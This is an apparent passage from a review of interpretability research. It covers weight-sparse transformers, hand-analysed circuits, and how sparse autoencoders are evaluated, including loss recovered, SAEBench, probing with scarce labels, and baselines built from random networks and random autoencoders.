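Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both the loss and the circuit size. A wider model has more places to put its nonzero weights. Choosing where to put a million weights among 100 million places takes about 8 bits of information per weight, while choosing among a billion takes about 11. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, because the same number of weights is spread over more neurons.

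The larger drawback is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Their 16-fold result doesn't account for this difference because it compares models with equal loss. A sparse model can therefore match a dense one in likelihood only if the dense one gets far less computation.

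Hardware is part of the problem, because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second for block multiplication on Nvidia's H100 chip, against about 60 trillion for other operations. They expect better software to help but think sparse models of this kind are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both the scaling problem and the amount of computing required as unsolved.

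### A circuit that predicts a mistake

People may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small, so Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three probably make the models seem easier to understand than they are.

One circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is higher.

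If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model recognizes a nested list. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found this mistake in both the complete model and the pruned circuit. They could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list.

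The prediction could have failed, so its success is much better evidence than inspection. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so they may use a similar method, although this doesn't prove it. More generally, tokens that were hard for the sparse models to predict tended to be hard for the dense models too. The correlation was close to that between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

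Other results are mixed. The components that close quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of its nodes have a single meaning across all the training text. For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces nodes with any value they normally take rather than with their average activation.

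They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. If bridges worked reliably, someone could keep the dense model's likelihood and study a readable counterpart, but these results are preliminary and come from two tasks on one small model.

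### Later work on sparse transformers

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights rather than circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison includes a coding model from Gao and colleagues, the dense model Pythia-70M, and a sparse and a dense model both trained on simple stories. The last pair is the most useful because Pythia-70M and the coding model differ in training text as well as sparsity.

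*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports experiments on models with about 416 million weights that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. The models have five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zeros, with three random seeds at each level. In the sparsest models, one weight in ten is nonzero, about 100 times the proportion in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the results may not carry over to those.

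*Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes the activations sparse instead of the weights, so it has a sparse code but dense connections. The loss on held-out text roughly followed

loss = c · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of the neuron layers and K sets how many neurons may be active. Under this formula, halving K raises the loss by about 1%, and a layer about 31% wider makes up for it. The paper suggests that highly sparse transformers may not need to sacrifice performance. As with Gao and colleagues' models, that depends on being allowed a larger network. The formula also comes from 35 small models, and it may not hold for much larger ones.

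### Loss recovered

An SAE computes a sparse code h from the activations x at one point in a language model, then reconstructs x from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while either penalizing the size of h or limiting how many of its entries can be nonzero. Each entry of h, called a latent, adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, and that direction can involve every channel.

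Fitting an SAE doesn't alter the language model, so its likelihood stays the same. To find out how much the sparse description leaves out, researchers put x̂ in place of x and measure the model's loss again. They often report the result as loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the original loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when all the activations at that point are set to zero. Suppose H is 3.0, H* is 3.2 and H₀ is 10.0. The SAE then recovers 6.8 of the 7.0 nats that zeroing the activations adds to the loss, or 97%.

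Even with 97% of the loss recovered, the model's loss is 0.2 nats per token higher. Its typical probability for the correct token is 18% lower, and the log-probability of a 500-token text is 100 nats lower. The percentage is high because removing the activations raises the loss so much. If removing them had raised the loss only to 6.0, the same SAE would have recovered 93%. Percentages from different layers or models are therefore hard to compare. Some papers also report the share of the damage that remains, which would be 3% in the first example. Reporting the increase of 0.2 nats avoids these problems, and researchers could compare it with a non-inferiority margin.

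### Does a better reconstruction make an SAE more useful?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent active at a time, by having a separate latent for every set of activations, but this would explain nothing. To see whether such a mismatch between reconstruction and explanation matters in practice, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. They mostly analyzed the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights.

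The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, recovered less of the loss than two leading designs with the same number of active latents. But within the usual range of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures. One of these tests whether an SAE can remove a bias. The researchers take a classifier that has learned to predict people's professions but also relies on their gender, and switch off a few latents related to gender. If the SAE separates the two concepts well, the classifier becomes better at identifying professions.

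Training for sparsity can make latents harder to interpret. Suppose one latent represents mammals and another represents pigs. A text about a pig activates both. If the pig latent also includes everything the mammal latent would have added, only the pig latent needs to activate, which makes the code sparser. But the mammal latent now responds to every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption, and give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails on an arbitrary 5% of them. An SAE can therefore score better on reconstruction and sparsity while its latents become less reliable as labels.

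The same conflict appeared when the number of latents increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, as larger SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and scored better on automated interpretability, but most designs became worse at separating concepts. Matryoshka's advantage in removing bias did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, so the ranking of designs also depends on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not enough.

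### Do SAE features help when labels are scarce?

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is grammatical, from a language model's activations. If an SAE already represents the right concepts separately, a probe that uses a few relevant latents should need fewer labels, because a correct restriction reduces variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

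For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with others trained on the original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. They scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

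Kantamneni and colleagues imagined someone who already has the ordinary probes and asks whether it is worth adding SAE probes. This person picks whichever probe does best on validation data, and only that probe's test score counts. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The harder conditions were:

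| Condition | Settings | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 20 sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | no average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | no average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 11 levels, up to half the labels flipped at random | no average improvement |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

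For wrong labels and distribution shift, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A latent that responds to a recognizable concept can fail under a distribution shift. One latent that responded to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Although its label was accurate for English, the latent represented the English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

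How much SAEs appeared to help also depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When each probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used all the tokens and the ordinary probes still used only the last one. After Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens too, the SAE probes won on just 8.7%.

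SAE latents did help the researchers notice problems in the data. One latent that responded to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models later classified about 25% of those labels as wrong. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples but only about as accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

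Only the labels were scarce in this study, as in the earlier ones on disentangled VAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect set of concepts might give probes only a small advantage, and they don't regard their results as a rejection of SAEs.

### Autoencoders fitted to random networks

To compute an automated interpretability score, a language model usually reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses that description to predict which other texts or words activate it. A high score shows that the description predicts activations well, but not that the network learned anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by fitting SAEs to transformers with random weights.

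They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and in others they replaced all except the learned representations of the tokens. As a further control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise each time a token appeared. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE.

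In the larger models, the latents of random transformers scored about as well as those of trained ones. The control with random noise scored near chance, so the test wasn't giving high scores to everything. The random transformers probably scored well because text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence, and a random network preserves much of that structure. For example, a latent that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

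Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 2.08 nats if it responds equally to eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

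Other experiments support a more favourable view of SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Their own smallest models also showed a larger gap. A 2024 study of chess found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, because an important idea such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. One could also argue that the SAEs described the random networks accurately, since those networks do carry information about individual words. The mistake would then be to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

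### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of the three found only three features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

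They then trained SAEs on real language models with three kinds of restriction. In one, the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move a little, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could adjust when each latent switched on only by changing its threshold. These are results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where higher is better:

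| SAE | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing test measures whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

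Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs. The claim relies on the best random version for each measure, which isn't always the same one. The SAE with random directions comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the reverse is true of the SAE with directions close to random. In tests over three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had three training runs, which is too few for the remaining comparisons to show that the versions are equally good.

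The SAE whose directions were kept close to random also still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to some learned direction, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 channels typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the possible learned component to about 0.31. Probing fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

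Their results are still a serious problem for the usual scores. A fully trained SAE beats one with random directions by only 0.03 on probing, even though the two differ greatly in explained variance. Some of the tests may also be too weak to detect a good SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained and random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so it seems none of them could edit facts there. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and suggest that new designs should have to clearly beat the random versions.

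A language model's own neurons and channels are an even simpler baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs did beat probes on individual channels, with an accuracy of 0.72 against 0.65 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE with directions close to random was about as accurate as the channels. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons of ordinary transformers are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Using neurons requires no extra training, and because nothing has to be reconstructed, it adds nothing to the model's loss.
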